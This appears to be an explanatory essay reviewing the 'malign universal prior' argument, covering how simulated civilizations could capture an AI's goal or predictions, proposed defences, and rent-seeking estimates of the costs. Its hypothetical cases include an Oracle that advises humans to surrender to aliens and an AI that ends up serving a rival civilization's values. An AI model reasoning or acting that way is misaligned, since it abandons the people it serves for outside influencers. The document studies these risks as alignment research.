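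The same participant suggested that the people working out the AI's goal could avoid bargaining until they understood it well enough. Those people could also notice anything that critics notice now. The participant was more worried that the outer AI might handle such bargaining badly and effectively abandon the search for its goal. The modelled person's refusal would work best against blackmailers who predict it and therefore don't make threats. It wouldn't affect a rival whose program has more weight than the person's, because that rival doesn't need the person's consent.

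### Inviting outside influence

Some designers might welcome influence from elsewhere. In *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, Bostrom (2014) suggests that if nobody can specify human values in time, designers could give an AI the goal of pleasing other AIs that might exist elsewhere, in the hope that some of them have values close enough to ours.

To do this, he gives the AI a "porous" value, which means one that concerns a very large region but costs little to satisfy in any one place. For example, the AI might want every other superintelligence to create a particular small data file, which he calls a cookie. The others could do so cheaply, and in exchange the AI would give them some influence over its actions. Apart from a very small extra term, its utility when things go well is

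U = U₁(1 + γU₂),

where U₁ is its main goal, U₂ is the fraction of other AIs that have made a cookie, and γ controls how much the AI cares about cookies. Suppose γ is 0.1 and the AI's main goal is to fill 100 billion galaxies with paperclips. Bostrom estimates that it would give up as many as a billion galaxies to raise U₂ from 0 to 1%, although his formula implies about 100 million.

Bostrom expects rivalry among the influencers. If the AI counts every superintelligence that makes a cookie, each could copy itself to gain more influence. Together they might waste as many resources on this contest as the influence is worth. An earlier version of the proposal, in which distant AIs build beacons for ours to find, has the same weakness because the distant AIs might use enormous resources to build bigger beacons.

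Bostrom's remedies mostly limit what additional effort can achieve. Each AI needs to make only one cookie, and copies don't count if the AI considers only superintelligences that arose independently. It could also consider only a fixed number of the closest superintelligences, so that making all the cookies doesn't use up the gains. A universal prior puts no such limits on the effort to gain weight. For another version of his proposal, Bostrom suggests keeping AIs specified by different distant civilizations in secure compartments and letting them negotiate a joint plan, but the rivals in Christiano's proposal have no such place to negotiate.

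### Removing the incentive to trade

Stuart Armstrong's *Acausal trade barriers* takes the opposite approach and tries to make an AI indifferent to deals with distant agents. In his example, Clippy wants paperclips and Stapley wants staples. They have no contact but reason identically. Each can make either one of the item it wants or ten of the item the other wants. Since they will make the same choice, each makes ten for the other and gets ten of what it wants instead of one.

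Now let X be an almost certain event that switches Clippy on, such as a button working properly. Armstrong replaces Clippy's utility p with

p′ = p − E(p | ¬X),

which subtracts the number of paperclips expected if the button had failed. Stapley can't observe the button, so it would have made ten paperclips for Clippy anyway. The ten paperclips therefore add nothing to p′. If Clippy makes one paperclip for itself, that one does count, because it wouldn't exist if the button had failed. With the same change to Stapley's utility, both stop cooperating, and each ends up with one item instead of ten.

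A commenter worried that such an AI might replace other paperclip producers with its own subagents so that their output would count as its own achievement. The correction also fails if the AI thinks it may be in a simulation, because the people running the simulation can observe its version of the button and reward it accordingly. One can define the AI's goal to apply mainly to universes with roughly our laws of physics, but then the AI will perform badly if it is in a simulation.

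Armstrong's correction would do little against capture, because it changes how an AI pursues a goal it already has. If a rival has supplied that goal, the corrected AI will still work for the rival with whatever resources it controls. The designers also can't apply the correction to Red and Green, whose agreement with each other depends on programs the designers didn't write.

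## Whether the decision-maker can keep the rivals out

The designers can't change how Red and Green reason, but they choose the prior and how their AI uses it. They might be able to choose both so that simulated civilizations have little or no influence. Most ideas for doing this come from forum discussions about prediction or learning a person's values, so one has to work out how well each would protect a utility function chosen by a universal prior.

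### Acting as if outside the simulation

A participant in one discussion imagined an alien superintelligence, Mu, with strong incentives to simulate a particular AI. An AI that knew about those incentives would have to consider it likely that it was inside Mu's simulation. The participant thought that most realistic AI designs have this problem, even those that never explicitly use a universal prior. Any AI has to predict a world much more complex than itself, and the abstract reasoning it uses for this will lead to much the same conclusions as reasoning about the prior.

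An AI that already knows its utility function can act as though it were outside the simulation, where more is at stake. Suppose, for example, that it assigns a 99.9% probability to being inside, but its choice affects a million times as much if it is outside. Weighting the stakes by probability gives 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 for the outside case and about 1 for the inside case. Updateless decision theory supports the same choice, because under it an agent chooses the policy that works best across all the situations it might be in, without first updating on which one it seems to be in.

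This doesn't work for an AI that is still learning its utility function, for example through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their behaviour. If the AI thinks it is probably in Mu's simulation, it will also think the person it is watching is probably a "muman", the participant's name for something that pretends to be human but has Mu's values. The AI can't dismiss this possibility by comparing stakes, because it measures stakes with the utility function it is trying to learn.

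Another participant asked why the AI couldn't just ignore Mu. Mu can corrupt the learning process only inside its own simulation, so an AI outside it that refused to consider simulations would watch a real human and learn real human values. The answer was that somebody would have to specify formally which hypotheses to ignore, which seems quite difficult. The participant agreed that they had overlooked this difficulty.

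Ignoring Mu would help even less with Christiano's 2012 proposal, which defines the AI's goal as the output of whatever programs the prior favours. A rival with enough weight therefore supplies the goal even if the AI is certain that nobody is simulating it. To keep the rival out, the designers would have to change the definition.

### Why a filter is hard to write

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* explains how a civilization could get around the obvious filter, which would exclude simulations. In its example, people use a machine to predict, from the data so far, what somebody in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. The machine takes into account that it is a physical device somewhere in the universe. Aliens who can guess the data build many similar physical machines, feed them the same data, and follow it with a message of their own choosing.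 Most machines that receive the data then receive the aliens' message, so the people's machine predicts that message.

Instead of simulations, the aliens could use some of the planets in their galaxies as "zoos", physical copies of Earth where tiny robots influence what the person in the room writes. A rule against simulations wouldn't exclude these planets.

A better filter might give more weight to places where the machine's predictions have larger effects, since an ordinary Earth can influence far more of the universe than a zoo can. But someone has to define "larger" before the machine has learned anything about the universe. If the definition overvalues some useless region of space, the aliens can use few resources to gain weight by giving their zoos control of that region. The post expresses pessimism about getting the definition right in advance, and reports that Christiano was pessimistic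 too.

A commenter pointed out that an agent with the correct utility function could judge importance for itself, so nobody would need to write such a definition. But the commenter also noted that if the agent learns its utility function by observing a teacher, aliens who can distort its predictions about the teacher can also distort the utility function.

### Penalizing long computations

A universal prior weights programs only by length, whereas a speed prior also penalizes long running times. In one simple version, each doubling of the running time lowers a program's weight as much as one extra bit of length. The penalty is then about 332 bits for a program that runs for 10^100 steps and about 83 bits for one that runs for 10^25.

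The 249-bit difference seems more than enough to reverse the rival's invented 30-bit lead over the intended hypothesis, but the intended hypothesis in that example also simulates a universe, so its penalty is similar. A program that modelled the brain directly could be much faster, but it would have to specify the brain in detail. If that took millions of bits, saving a few hundred on running time would make little difference.

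The designers could instead set an absolute limit on running time. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a computable stand-in that has such a limit and whose predictions still don't depend much on the choice of machine. A low enough limit would exclude every program that simulates a universe from its beginning, including the intended hypothesis if it works that way.

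Neither version excludes a fast program that reasons about civilizations without simulating them. *Some problems with making induction benign* predicts that speed priors will fail for this reason. A short, efficient program could use some laws of physics and a general method for estimating probabilities to infer that Earth is probably in a zoo. A commenter objected that this program would still have to simulate the aliens to find out what they would write. The commenter also didn't see how the program could get more weight than one for an Earth that aliens never control, unless many kinds of zoo each had about as much weight as the real Earth.

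nostalgebraist raises a more general objection in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*. The argument for capture needs a gap between the computing power it takes to use a prior and the power it takes to understand that prior well enough to control it. nostalgebraist applies this to speed priors too. One reply was that such gaps are very common, because almost any problem has several solutions that differ greatly in efficiency. The reply accepted that agents inside a hypothesis must predict more efficiently than the system that contains them. A decision-maker who already used the best available method would therefore be safe from this kind of capture, but it is hard to know that no better method exists.

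Christiano suggested that some neural networks are probably safe because they can't reuse their parameters. Each step of computation needs its own correctly set parameters, so a long computation needs about as many parameters as a long description. By contrast, a large enough network that applies the same parameters in many places can simulate the Game of Life.

A penalty this severe would be awkward for the 2012 definition, which requires a program to follow a person through centuries of thought. The designers could apply the penalty only while the program reproduces the recording, and let it run for as long as necessary afterwards. But any agents inside a program that reproduced the recording would also have unlimited time to plan afterwards.

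### Making the rivals' update first

Part of the anthropic update, called the lexical update, comes from the rivals aiming only at people who use a suitable version of the prior. *Clarifying The Malignity of the Universal Prior*, a post by the forum user interstice, is about this part. If the designers built the same update into their prior, the rivals would no longer gain anything by making it.

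Xu guesses that the lexical update is worth 20 to 30 bits and the restriction to important decisions about 10. In the earlier example, the intended hypothesis took 250 bits and the rival 220. Suppose the rival's 50 bits for choosing a target already reflect a lexical update worth 25 bits. Giving the intended hypothesis the same reduction brings it to 225 bits, still 5 bits longer than the rival. If the designers could also match the 10 bits for importance, it would be 5 bits shorter.

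A commenter on *Some problems with making induction benign* proposed one way of doing this, which is to let hypotheses refer to the AI's own source code while adding little to their length. A program could then find the AI by searching the universe for that code. The commenter also suggested letting hypotheses use models of physics with little added length. Both changes could greatly shorten the intended hypothesis.

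None of this excludes any rivals. The commenter only aimed to bring the correct hypothesis's weight into the same range as the rivals' weights. The rivals could also refer to the AI's code, although a civilization that already aims at this AI would gain less from doing so. The designers also can't work out which universes contain users of their language without a prior over universes, which they would have to write in some language too.

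Another approach, considered in a separate discussion, is to choose the output channel at random from simple machines with a fixed number of states, instead of favouring channels with short descriptions. One possible loophole is a very short "physics" that runs every program at once, with the channel picking out one program's output. But to pick out an n-bit program, the channel would need a particular arrangement of about n states. In a machine with m states, the probability of getting that arrangement by chance is roughly m^(−n). For a 20-bit program and a 1,000-state machine, this is about 10^−60, compared with about one in a million under a simplicity prior.

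This closes the loophole but doesn't remove every advantage. One participant conceded that a simulation hypothesis may explain very well why the AI finds itself at a moment so suitable for an attack. That explanation would then help specify where the observations come from.

### Predicting the simulators in advance

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy proposes a field called metacosmology that could make a filter possible (*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*). Its researchers would study which simple laws of physics produce intelligent life, what the resulting minds want, what resources they have and how their civilizations develop. From this they would derive a probability distribution over specific simulation hypotheses. The designers might then be able to construct an "atheist prior" that excludes those hypotheses.

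Kosoy warns that this might be very difficult in practice. The researchers would have to predict civilizations in universes nobody has observed, and the filter might miss any they failed to predict. The research could also be dangerous, because people who know what potential simulators want are easier for those simulators to blackmail. Kosoy therefore thinks the researchers would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail.

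*distant SIs*, a page first published on Arbital, gives nearly the opposite advice, which is to build AIs that don't think about alien civilizations at all, if possible. An AI that models a hostile superintelligence in detail might create one inside itself, which could then escape, and detailed models of alien minds might also be capable of suffering. The page argues that no known immediate problem requires an AI to think about distant civilizations.

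Kosoy agrees that the danger depends on how much the AI knows about metacosmology. But ignorance is an unreliable defence when a universal prior defines the AI's goal. An AI that has never considered simulated civilizations might serve human values because it mistakenly believes that the modelled person determines its goal. However, if it is trying to maximize the number that the definition actually specifies, it has a strong reason to discover the mistake.

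### Inferring the user's goal

Kosoy's PreDCA avoids the hypothetical person at an impossible computer. It takes a program G that represents the user and gives each possible utility function U a weight proportional to

2^(−K(U)) / P(G, U).

K(U) is the length of the shortest program for U. P(G, U) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would do at least as well, judged by U, as the policy that G follows. A function gets a high weight if it is simple and the user is unusually good at satisfying it. For example, a 100-bit function scores 2^50 if only one policy in 2^150 satisfies it at least as well as the user does. An 80-bit function scores only 2^10 if one policy in 2^90 does.

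The result depends on how one chooses the random policies. If every sequence of actions is equally likely, the formula favours a version of the useless explanation that a person wants to do exactly what they do. This utility function gives 1 for behaving exactly like the user and 0 for anything else. If the user's behaviour takes B bits to describe, the function also takes about B bits. But a random policy matches the user on n two-way choices with a probability of only 2^(−n), so the function's score is about 2^(n−B), which grows without limit as n increases.

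The remedy is to favour simple policies as well. The user's policy then has a probability of about 2^(−B), which limits the useless function's score to about 1. A simpler goal can score higher than the useless function if every policy that serves that goal better than the user's is very complex.

A commenter worried that the formula would still choose the wrong values. An ordinary person's behaviour might serve a function that measures happiness by certain chemicals in the brain about as well as one that measures what people would value after much more thought. The chemical one is probably simpler, and if it is 40 bits shorter, it gets about a trillion times as much weight. No one can calculate K(U) exactly either, so the AI would have to make increasingly informed guesses about it.

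Simulators make this harder because the AI uses the formula to infer the goals of whatever program it has identified as the user. The result depends on everything that program would do, including in situations nobody has observed. A muman that behaves like a human until the observations end is therefore a different G from the human, with a different goal. The formula also measures ability, since a smaller P(G, U) means that fewer policies do as well as the user. A limit on this measure could exclude an obviously superhuman user, but Mu could get around this by giving the muman only human abilities.

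In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy also describes an agent that uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single prior and chooses the action whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. In the earlier example of three plans, suppose the rival's weight could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. The plans that serve only one side could each score as little as 0.1, while the compromise always scores at least 0.71. The agent would choose the compromise, so a difference of one or two bits in the hypotheses' lengths would no longer decide the outcome. But the compromise would still score well by the rival's utility function.

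### Acting only where the hypotheses agree

Alternatively, the AI could avoid doing anything that depends on which hypothesis is right. The commenter who suggested easy access to the source code also proposed a cautious form of inverse reinforcement learning for an AI that can't tell a correct hypothesis from a malicious one. Whenever the two predict different actions by the teacher and the AI then sees what the teacher does, the malicious one loses weight, so its inhabitants will probably keep its predictions the same as the correct one's until late. The AI would therefore give little importance to the times it is uncertain about and learn only what the teacher is trying to achieve in the meantime.

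Goals learned this way would be instrumental, or steps towards something else. The AI might learn that the teacher wants to repair a power station next month without learning what the teacher ultimately wants for the world. Someone replied that this was a decent approach for people who are content with instrumental goals and plan to build up from them in stages. The approach resembles "knows what it knows" learning, in which a system declines to answer when it is uncertain.

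This method gives up what the 2012 proposal was meant to provide, a complete goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions. It also relies on new observations of the teacher, which the 2012 definition doesn't allow for. It seems the most promising of these defences for designers who can supervise an AI and correct it over time, because they wouldn't have to identify every simulator.

### Is the universal prior to blame?

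*"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* (Matolcsi, 2024) contends that the universal prior isn't essential to the problem. In its example, humanity asks a superintelligent Oracle whether to fight an alien civilization or accept its territorial demands. The Oracle honestly predicts which choice the President will approve of ten years later. By ordinary reasoning, the President would approve of fighting.

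But the Oracle also considers that other civilizations could easily simulate it at this moment, perhaps millions of times. It concludes that it is probably in such a simulation, and that the simulators' values probably resemble the aliens' more than humanity's. These simulators would show the Oracle a satisfied President if it had recommended surrender and a dissatisfied one if it had recommended war. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will approve of surrender, and a real Oracle that reasoned the same way would advise real humans to surrender.

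Matolcsi identifies two mistakes. The Oracle may assign different probabilities from the humans it advises, because simulators interested only in the Oracle have no reason to simulate a farmer on the border. More importantly, the humans asked about probabilities when they cared about expected value. A decision made outside a simulation can affect a large part of the universe, so it should count for much more than the same decision in a simulation that uses little compute.

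He brings in a universal prior only because the universe may be infinite. If infinitely many copies of the Oracle see each outcome, the Oracle can't count them, and a universal prior is one way to weight them. In his story the simulators gain influence by running many simulations, whereas in Christiano's one simulation may be enough if it has a short description in a simple universe.

The two arguments have the same structure, but the simulators' influence still depends on the prior. If the Oracle counts copies, a million simulations outnumber one real Oracle. Under a universal prior, the extra bits needed to specify one of those simulations generally cancel that advantage. A civilization might therefore dominate one kind of reasoning but have little influence on the other.

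Matolcsi's remedy also requires a utility function. It works for people who know roughly what they value and can judge a decision by its consequences. An AI still learning its goal is in the same position as the one that couldn't rule out Mu.

Another forum participant blamed inaccurate priors in general, because any prior wrong by a few orders of magnitude gives some universes too much weight, and intelligent agents in those universes may notice and exploit the error. In a separate discussion, someone doubted that most such errors can be exploited, because agents who evolve in a universe that the prior overrates will probably share its bias and aim at other universes that fit it. For example, if a prior overrates grid universes, agents in one may spend most of their effort on others, which would make them weaker competitors for a decision in our universe.

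Even people who accept the argument disagree about how much it matters. Charlie Steiner gave his view in the title of a 2022 post, *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.*, which abramdemski lists among the variations on Christiano's argument. Matolcsi also thinks the problem probably doesn't matter in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build and its predictions are dangerous to rely on for more ordinary reasons. The participant who imagined Mu would disagree, because in their view most realistic AIs have the problem whether or not their designers use a universal prior.

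X4vier doubts that trying to manipulate the prior is worthwhile, partly because each civilization has many rivals with opposing values. One respondent pointed out that if this competition kept every civilization away, the prior would be free of manipulation, and the next civilization to try would gain a great deal of influence. If the competition is already fierce, civilizations are already manipulating the prior. The respondent accepted that competition would somewhat limit the manipulation.

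## What the competition could cost, and how uncertain the cost is

Competition may discourage some civilizations from trying to influence the prior. Those that try anyway use up resources in their own universes, and if one succeeds, the designers lose resources in ours. People inside simulations may suffer as well. Reducing one of these harms can increase another. For example, if controlling an output channel took more resources, each civilization that tried would lose more, but fewer would try and the designers would be safer.

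### What the designers could lose

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* describes Christiano's suggestion that a desperate humanity could, as a last resort, use the prior to construct a utility function that will control the entire future. Xu expects such an important decision to attract simulated civilizations, and expects the resulting function to represent the values of one of their universes. The function might still contain some fraction of human values if the civilizations trade with each other and with us.

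How much such a fraction is worth depends on how much people value additional resources. Suppose a deal leaves 1% of the AI's resources for human purposes. If every unit of resources is worth the same, people keep 1% of the value. If value rises with the square root of resources, they keep 10%. If they mainly want one flourishing civilization around one star, 1% of the resources is almost as good as all of them.

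Xu points out that the winner might also use its new universe to capture others, by writing on output channels there to influence more decisions elsewhere. Each captured universe would give it more places to write from. But programs for more complicated universes have exponentially less weight, so each capture would add little to the winner's influence. Xu thinks the cumulative effect could be quite strong or nonexistent.

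### The cost of working out the goal

The AI may use a lot of resources to work out its goal, even if no rival interferes. In principle it doesn't have to run the program that defines U, but an early reader of Christiano's proposal warned that in practice it might "eat the universe" if it needed that much computing power.

The comparison to counting primes in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* shows how little computation such reasoning can take. The number of primes below N is approximately N divided by its natural logarithm. For N = 2^(2^100), this simple formula is off by only about one part in 10^30. But nobody knows a comparable formula for what a person would conclude after centuries of reflection.

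An AI could use up a great deal of its resources working out its goal and still be acting sensibly by its own standards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that U is proportional to the resources left when the AI starts to act on its goal. The AI expects a rating of 0.5 if it acts on its current guess immediately, and 0.9 times the fraction of resources left if it first works out what the modelled person wants. It then gains from the calculation as long as the calculation uses less than 44% of the resources. If the AI expected only 0.01 from its current guess, it would be willing to use almost 99%.

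One participant in the 2012 discussion described a class of such systems, which have the right goal in a form they haven't worked out yet. The participant feared that an AI with a definition as complicated as Christiano's would never finish working it out and would use up the universe without producing anything of value.

Rival hypotheses could make the AI's calculation harder. If only faithful models of the person have much weight, the AI has to predict that person. If simulated civilizations have weight too, it also has to predict which ones take part, what each reports and how each responds to the others. Nobody has estimated how much more computing this would take.

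### Harm to simulated people

A reader of the 2012 proposal imagined kidnapping someone and keeping them in a box for the rest of their life to answer one moral question. The prisoner might become resentful, develop a mental illness after ten years and give the wrong answer out of spite. A simulated copy of the prisoner's brain would feel the same way. Ending the simulation as soon as the answer arrives wouldn't help, because the simulated person might think mostly about their approaching death.

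Christiano answered that the modelled person could make their surroundings very pleasant. Another reader doubted that a moral person would also recreate other people by simulating worlds like Earth, since some of those worlds would contain terrible suffering.

People can define U and reason about the prior without running any of the simulations. If a mind can suffer only when somebody runs it, the danger comes from AIs or civilizations that run detailed simulations to find out what others will do.

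The rivals might run a great many simulations. In Christiano's 2021 story, perhaps one civilization in a million defines simplicity in a suitable way. A rival that searched by simulating one history after another would need about a million histories to find each suitable civilization. If 10 billion people live in each history, that is 10^16 simulated lives per suitable civilization. Christiano thought this direct search would probably take too much computing power, and that the rival would have to rely on a scientific project lasting billions of years. Such a project might use rough models with no people in them.

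In a separate discussion, someone suggested simulating many civilizations to learn from their philosophy. They argued that even millions of simulations would use very little computing power compared with the resources of a whole universe, which a philosophical mistake could waste. Civilizations might also be running such simulations for other purposes, so learning from them would take almost no extra computing power. This estimate covers only computing power, not the harm to the people inside the simulations, and civilizations would probably run more simulations if each one took less computing power.

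### What the rivals would spend

If, as Christiano thinks, a civilization needs to control only a few regions of its universe, an attempt would probably take few resources. The inhabitants might even come to give these regions a kind of spiritual significance. Xu adds that very small regions might provide most of the possible influence.

How small depends on how many rules there are of each length. If there is one rule of each length, the ten shortest have 99.9% of the weight. If instead each extra bit multiplies the number of rules by 1.9 and halves the weight of each, a civilization needs about 9,000 channels to cover half the weight and about 4 trillion to cover 90%. Even 4 trillion small sites would take up very little of a universe like ours, which has far more stars than that.

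The methods in Christiano's story include extreme high-energy experiments, giant structures and huge numbers of cameras. He thought many of these would take only a tiny fraction of such a large civilization's resources. But a tiny fraction of a universe can still be a lot in absolute terms, since a billionth of 100 billion galaxies is 100 galaxies.

The critic who thought that inhabitants can't identify their output channel also denied that they could influence the output through any region without great sacrifice. If a program has a lot of weight, its output probably depends on the most complex features of its world, because a much simpler program could have printed anything found in a simple region. To influence the output, the inhabitants would therefore have to make great sacrifices to reshape their society. For example, someone who wanted outside observers to believe that virtue is rewarded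 could do little more than reward virtuous people and hope that somebody was watching. If only one inhabitant in 1,000 cared about influencing the output, the others probably wouldn't let that person decide how their society develops.

This objection is strongest for a program that has been printing its output all along. If a program starts printing only after the civilization is ready, as Christiano envisioned, its output need not reflect the civilization's earlier history. So a region that takes few resources to influence seems possible, but Christiano's most concrete example uses the Game of Life, which he called an unrealistic choice of physics.

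### A contest for a fixed prize

Even if each attempt uses few resources, competition could make the total large. Economists study a similar problem called rent seeking, in which people spend resources to capture an existing benefit instead of creating a new one. For example, several companies may lobby for the same monopoly licence, and the losers don't get their money back. Dickson credits the economist Gordon Tullock with the first formal analysis of such contests, published in 1980. Its central concept is rent dissipation, which compares total spending with the value of the prize.

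In the simplest version of Tullock's model, a contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a contestant spends x and all the others together spend Y, its expected gain from a prize worth V is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises the first term by V · Y/(x + Y)². The contestant keeps spending until this amount falls to 1, the cost of the unit. If there are n equal contestants who are risk-neutral (they care only about the average gain), Y is (n − 1)x and each spends V(n − 1)/n², for a total of V(n − 1)/n.

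| Number of rivals | Spending by each | Total spending | Average gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% of the prize | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 22.2% | 66.7% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 9% | 90% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.99% | 99% | 0.01% |

*Rent-seeking and Tullock’s model* works through an example with three contestants and a prize of €120. Each contestant spends €26.67, for a total of €80, and gains €13.33 on average.

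The number of rivals is also uncertain. Higgins, Shughart and Tollison, in *Free entry and efficient rent seeking*, describe an older view that people spend exactly $1 to capture $1. In *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking*, they call it unsatisfactory to take the number of bidders as given. If each rival must first spend 1% of the prize to enter, for instance on simulating other universes, rivals keep entering until the average gain in the table falls to 1%, which happens at ten rivals. Together they spend 10% of the prize on entering and 90% on competing, which uses up the whole prize. If entering took 25% of the prize, only two rivals would enter, but they would still use up all of it.

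Designers could increase the resources needed to enter the competition. Xu mentions letting the choice of machine depend on very precise historical data, so that a civilization would need a compute-intensive simulation to find out which version of the prior the designers use. In this simple model, that would reduce the number of rivals but not the total waste.

### How well the model fits the prior

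The model needs some link between spending and weight. Christiano thought that, at least for many kinds of rules, the chance of the data being read would grow roughly in proportion to the number of places they were written. Under the mixture rule, a rival gets a share of the AI's resources instead of a chance at all of them, but a risk-neutral rival is indifferent between the two.

The shares need not be proportional to the weights, though. When every rival reports a square-root utility function, the AI divides its resources in proportion to the squares of the weights. This makes extra weight more valuable, so two equal rivals together spend the entire prize instead of half of it.

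Under the single-hypothesis rule, the rival with the most weight always wins, as in an auction where the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* analyses this case. In equilibrium, average total spending never exceeds the prize, but because bidders choose their bids partly at random, they sometimes spend more than the prize in total. With two bidders and a prize of 1, each picks a bid at random between 0 and 1, so their bids add up to more than 1 half the time. This share approaches 44% as the number of bidders grows without limit.

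The assumption of equal rivals matters much more. Suppose Red's program is shorter than Green's, so the same spending gives Red more weight. With a difference of one bit, the two together spend 44% of the prize, close to the 50% for equal rivals. With ten bits, they spend 0.2%, and with 20 bits, about two millionths. When the difference is large, Green has too little chance of winning to justify spending much, and Red can win without spending much. Adding another thousand rivals as weak as Green hardly changes the total.

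Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, prove that total spending in large contests approaches the value of the prize even if the contestants differ, provided that extra spending brings each one diminishing and limited returns. So the contest may still use up much of the prize's value if many civilizations have programs about as short as Red's. In an intermediate case, one rival has the shortest program, two have programs one bit longer, four have programs two bits longer, and so on. Only the first three rivals gain by spending anything, and together they spend 56% of the prize's value.

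### Ceilings and agreements

Spending may stop being useful long before it reaches these levels, because once a civilization has written on every channel simple enough to matter, further effort gains it almost nothing. If ten equal rivals each reach this point after spending 0.1% of the prize, they spend 1% of it in total instead of 90%. Christiano's view that control requires only a few regions implies that this limit on useful spending is low.

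An agreement could have the same effect. Suppose the ten rivals each cut their spending from 9% of the prize to 0.09%. Their chances of winning stay equal, so each rival's average gain rises from 1% of the prize to 9.91%. But if one rival breaks the agreement and spends 8.19%, its chance of winning rises to 91% and its average gain to about 83%. So the more an agreement saves, the more tempting it is to break, unless the rivals reason so similarly that none can expect to break it alone.

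Xu suggests that when 100 equally influential universes want different things, they could also save effort by each acting with a probability of only 1%. Each would still get about a hundredth of the resources on average. If they randomize independently for every decision, there is a 37% chance that none acts, in which case the designers escape all 100. There is also a 37% chance that exactly one acts and a 26% chance that two or more do. Together, the universes use about a hundredth of the effort they would if all of them acted every time.

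### Rivals who never observe one another

Contestants in Tullock's model choose their spending without seeing what the others choose, so the lack of contact between civilizations doesn't by itself prevent the model from applying. But the model assumes that contestants know how many others there are and how strong they are. A simulated civilization can't learn this from earlier contests, as companies can, because it never finds out the result of any contest.

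Mistakes about the number of competitors could then increase or reduce the waste. If each of ten rivals believes it has only one competitor, each spends 25% of the prize and the total is 250%. If each believes it has 99 competitors, each spends 0.99% and the total is about 10%.

Risk neutrality could be a reasonable assumption for a civilization that already controls a universe and sees ours as a small addition. It fits less well if the civilization cares about our universe for some special reason and would be satisfied with a modest share of it.

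The value of the prize, V, is harder to estimate. A civilization receives nothing from our universe, so V is only what it would give up at home to see its goals promoted here. Many civilizations might give up nothing. V also depends on the chance that the attempt makes any difference, since the AI's reasoning may not reflect what the civilization does. If that chance is one in 1,000, V and the spending in the table both shrink by a factor of 1,000.

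### Four uncertain factors

For the designers, one can get a rough idea of the expected loss by multiplying four factors. The inputs below are illustrations, not estimates.

| Factor | Low case | High case | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that someone really uses the prior this way | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Probability that rivals outweigh the intended hypothesis | 0.1 | 0.9 | 9 |
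| Probability that the rivals fail to agree | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fraction of value lost | 0.01 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Expected loss | one in a million | about 11% | about 110,000 |

Each probability applies only if the previous conditions hold, so estimating the probabilities separately is risky. For example, people who go ahead despite all the warnings may be unusually careless, and might then choose a version of the prior that is especially easy to capture.

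The result is most sensitive to the probability that someone uses the prior to choose a powerful AI's goal. In the table, the fraction of value lost has just as large an effect, but it can rise at most a hundredfold from its low value of 0.01, since at 1 all the value is lost. The probability of use could be arbitrarily small. If it were one in a million, the high case would drop from 11% to about one in four million.

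There are good reasons to think this probability is low, including that the prior is uncomputable and that Christiano himself advises against running such an AI. But the desperate humanity Xu describes might ignore this advice, and an AI might reason about the prior even if nobody intended it to.

People who know the argument well disagree strongly about whether the rivals would outweigh the intended hypothesis. An estimate near 0.5 would express ignorance, not an even split of the weight. For the intended hypothesis to hold between 10% and 90% of the weight against a single rival, their lengths must be within about three bits of each other. If every difference from 100 bits in the rival's favour to 100 bits against it is equally likely, the chance of this is only about 3%. In almost all the remaining cases, the rival holds nearly all of the weight or nearly none.

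The probability that the rivals fail to agree belongs in the calculation only if an agreement would protect human values. Red and Green could agree, save most of their effort and still leave the designers with nothing. If agreements never include human values, this factor should be 1, which raises the low case to one in 100,000 and the high case to about 22%. Christiano expected civilizations to use their influence to serve compromise values, but he recognised that this was a minority view. Even if he is right, human values would benefit only if the compromise included them.

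The fraction of value lost could also exceed 1 if some outcomes are worse than having nothing. A rival that carried out a threat might deliberately bring about what somebody else most wants to prevent, and it could do so in our universe.

If both cases are equally likely, the average expected loss is 5.6%, nearly all of it from the high case. The midpoint between the cases on a logarithmic scale, about 0.03%, is therefore a poor estimate for someone unsure which is closer to the truth. Even a 1% chance that the high case is right gives an expected loss of about 0.1%, more than 1,000 times the low figure. Better evidence about the high case would therefore be more useful than refining the low one. Kosoy's metacosmology might provide some of that evidence, but the field is still hypothetical.

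The product leaves out any resources the rivals use and any suffering by simulated people. Those losses don't depend on whether anyone in our universe uses the prior, because a civilization will compete if it expects enough people somewhere to use it. Xu considers the possibility that everyone reasons alike and concludes that the prior is too dangerous to use, which would leave the rivals with nothing to influence. All the losses would then disappear. But competing could still be worthwhile if people in a few universes failed to see the danger, especially in universes with so much computing power that people could start using a close approximation as soon as somebody thought of the idea.
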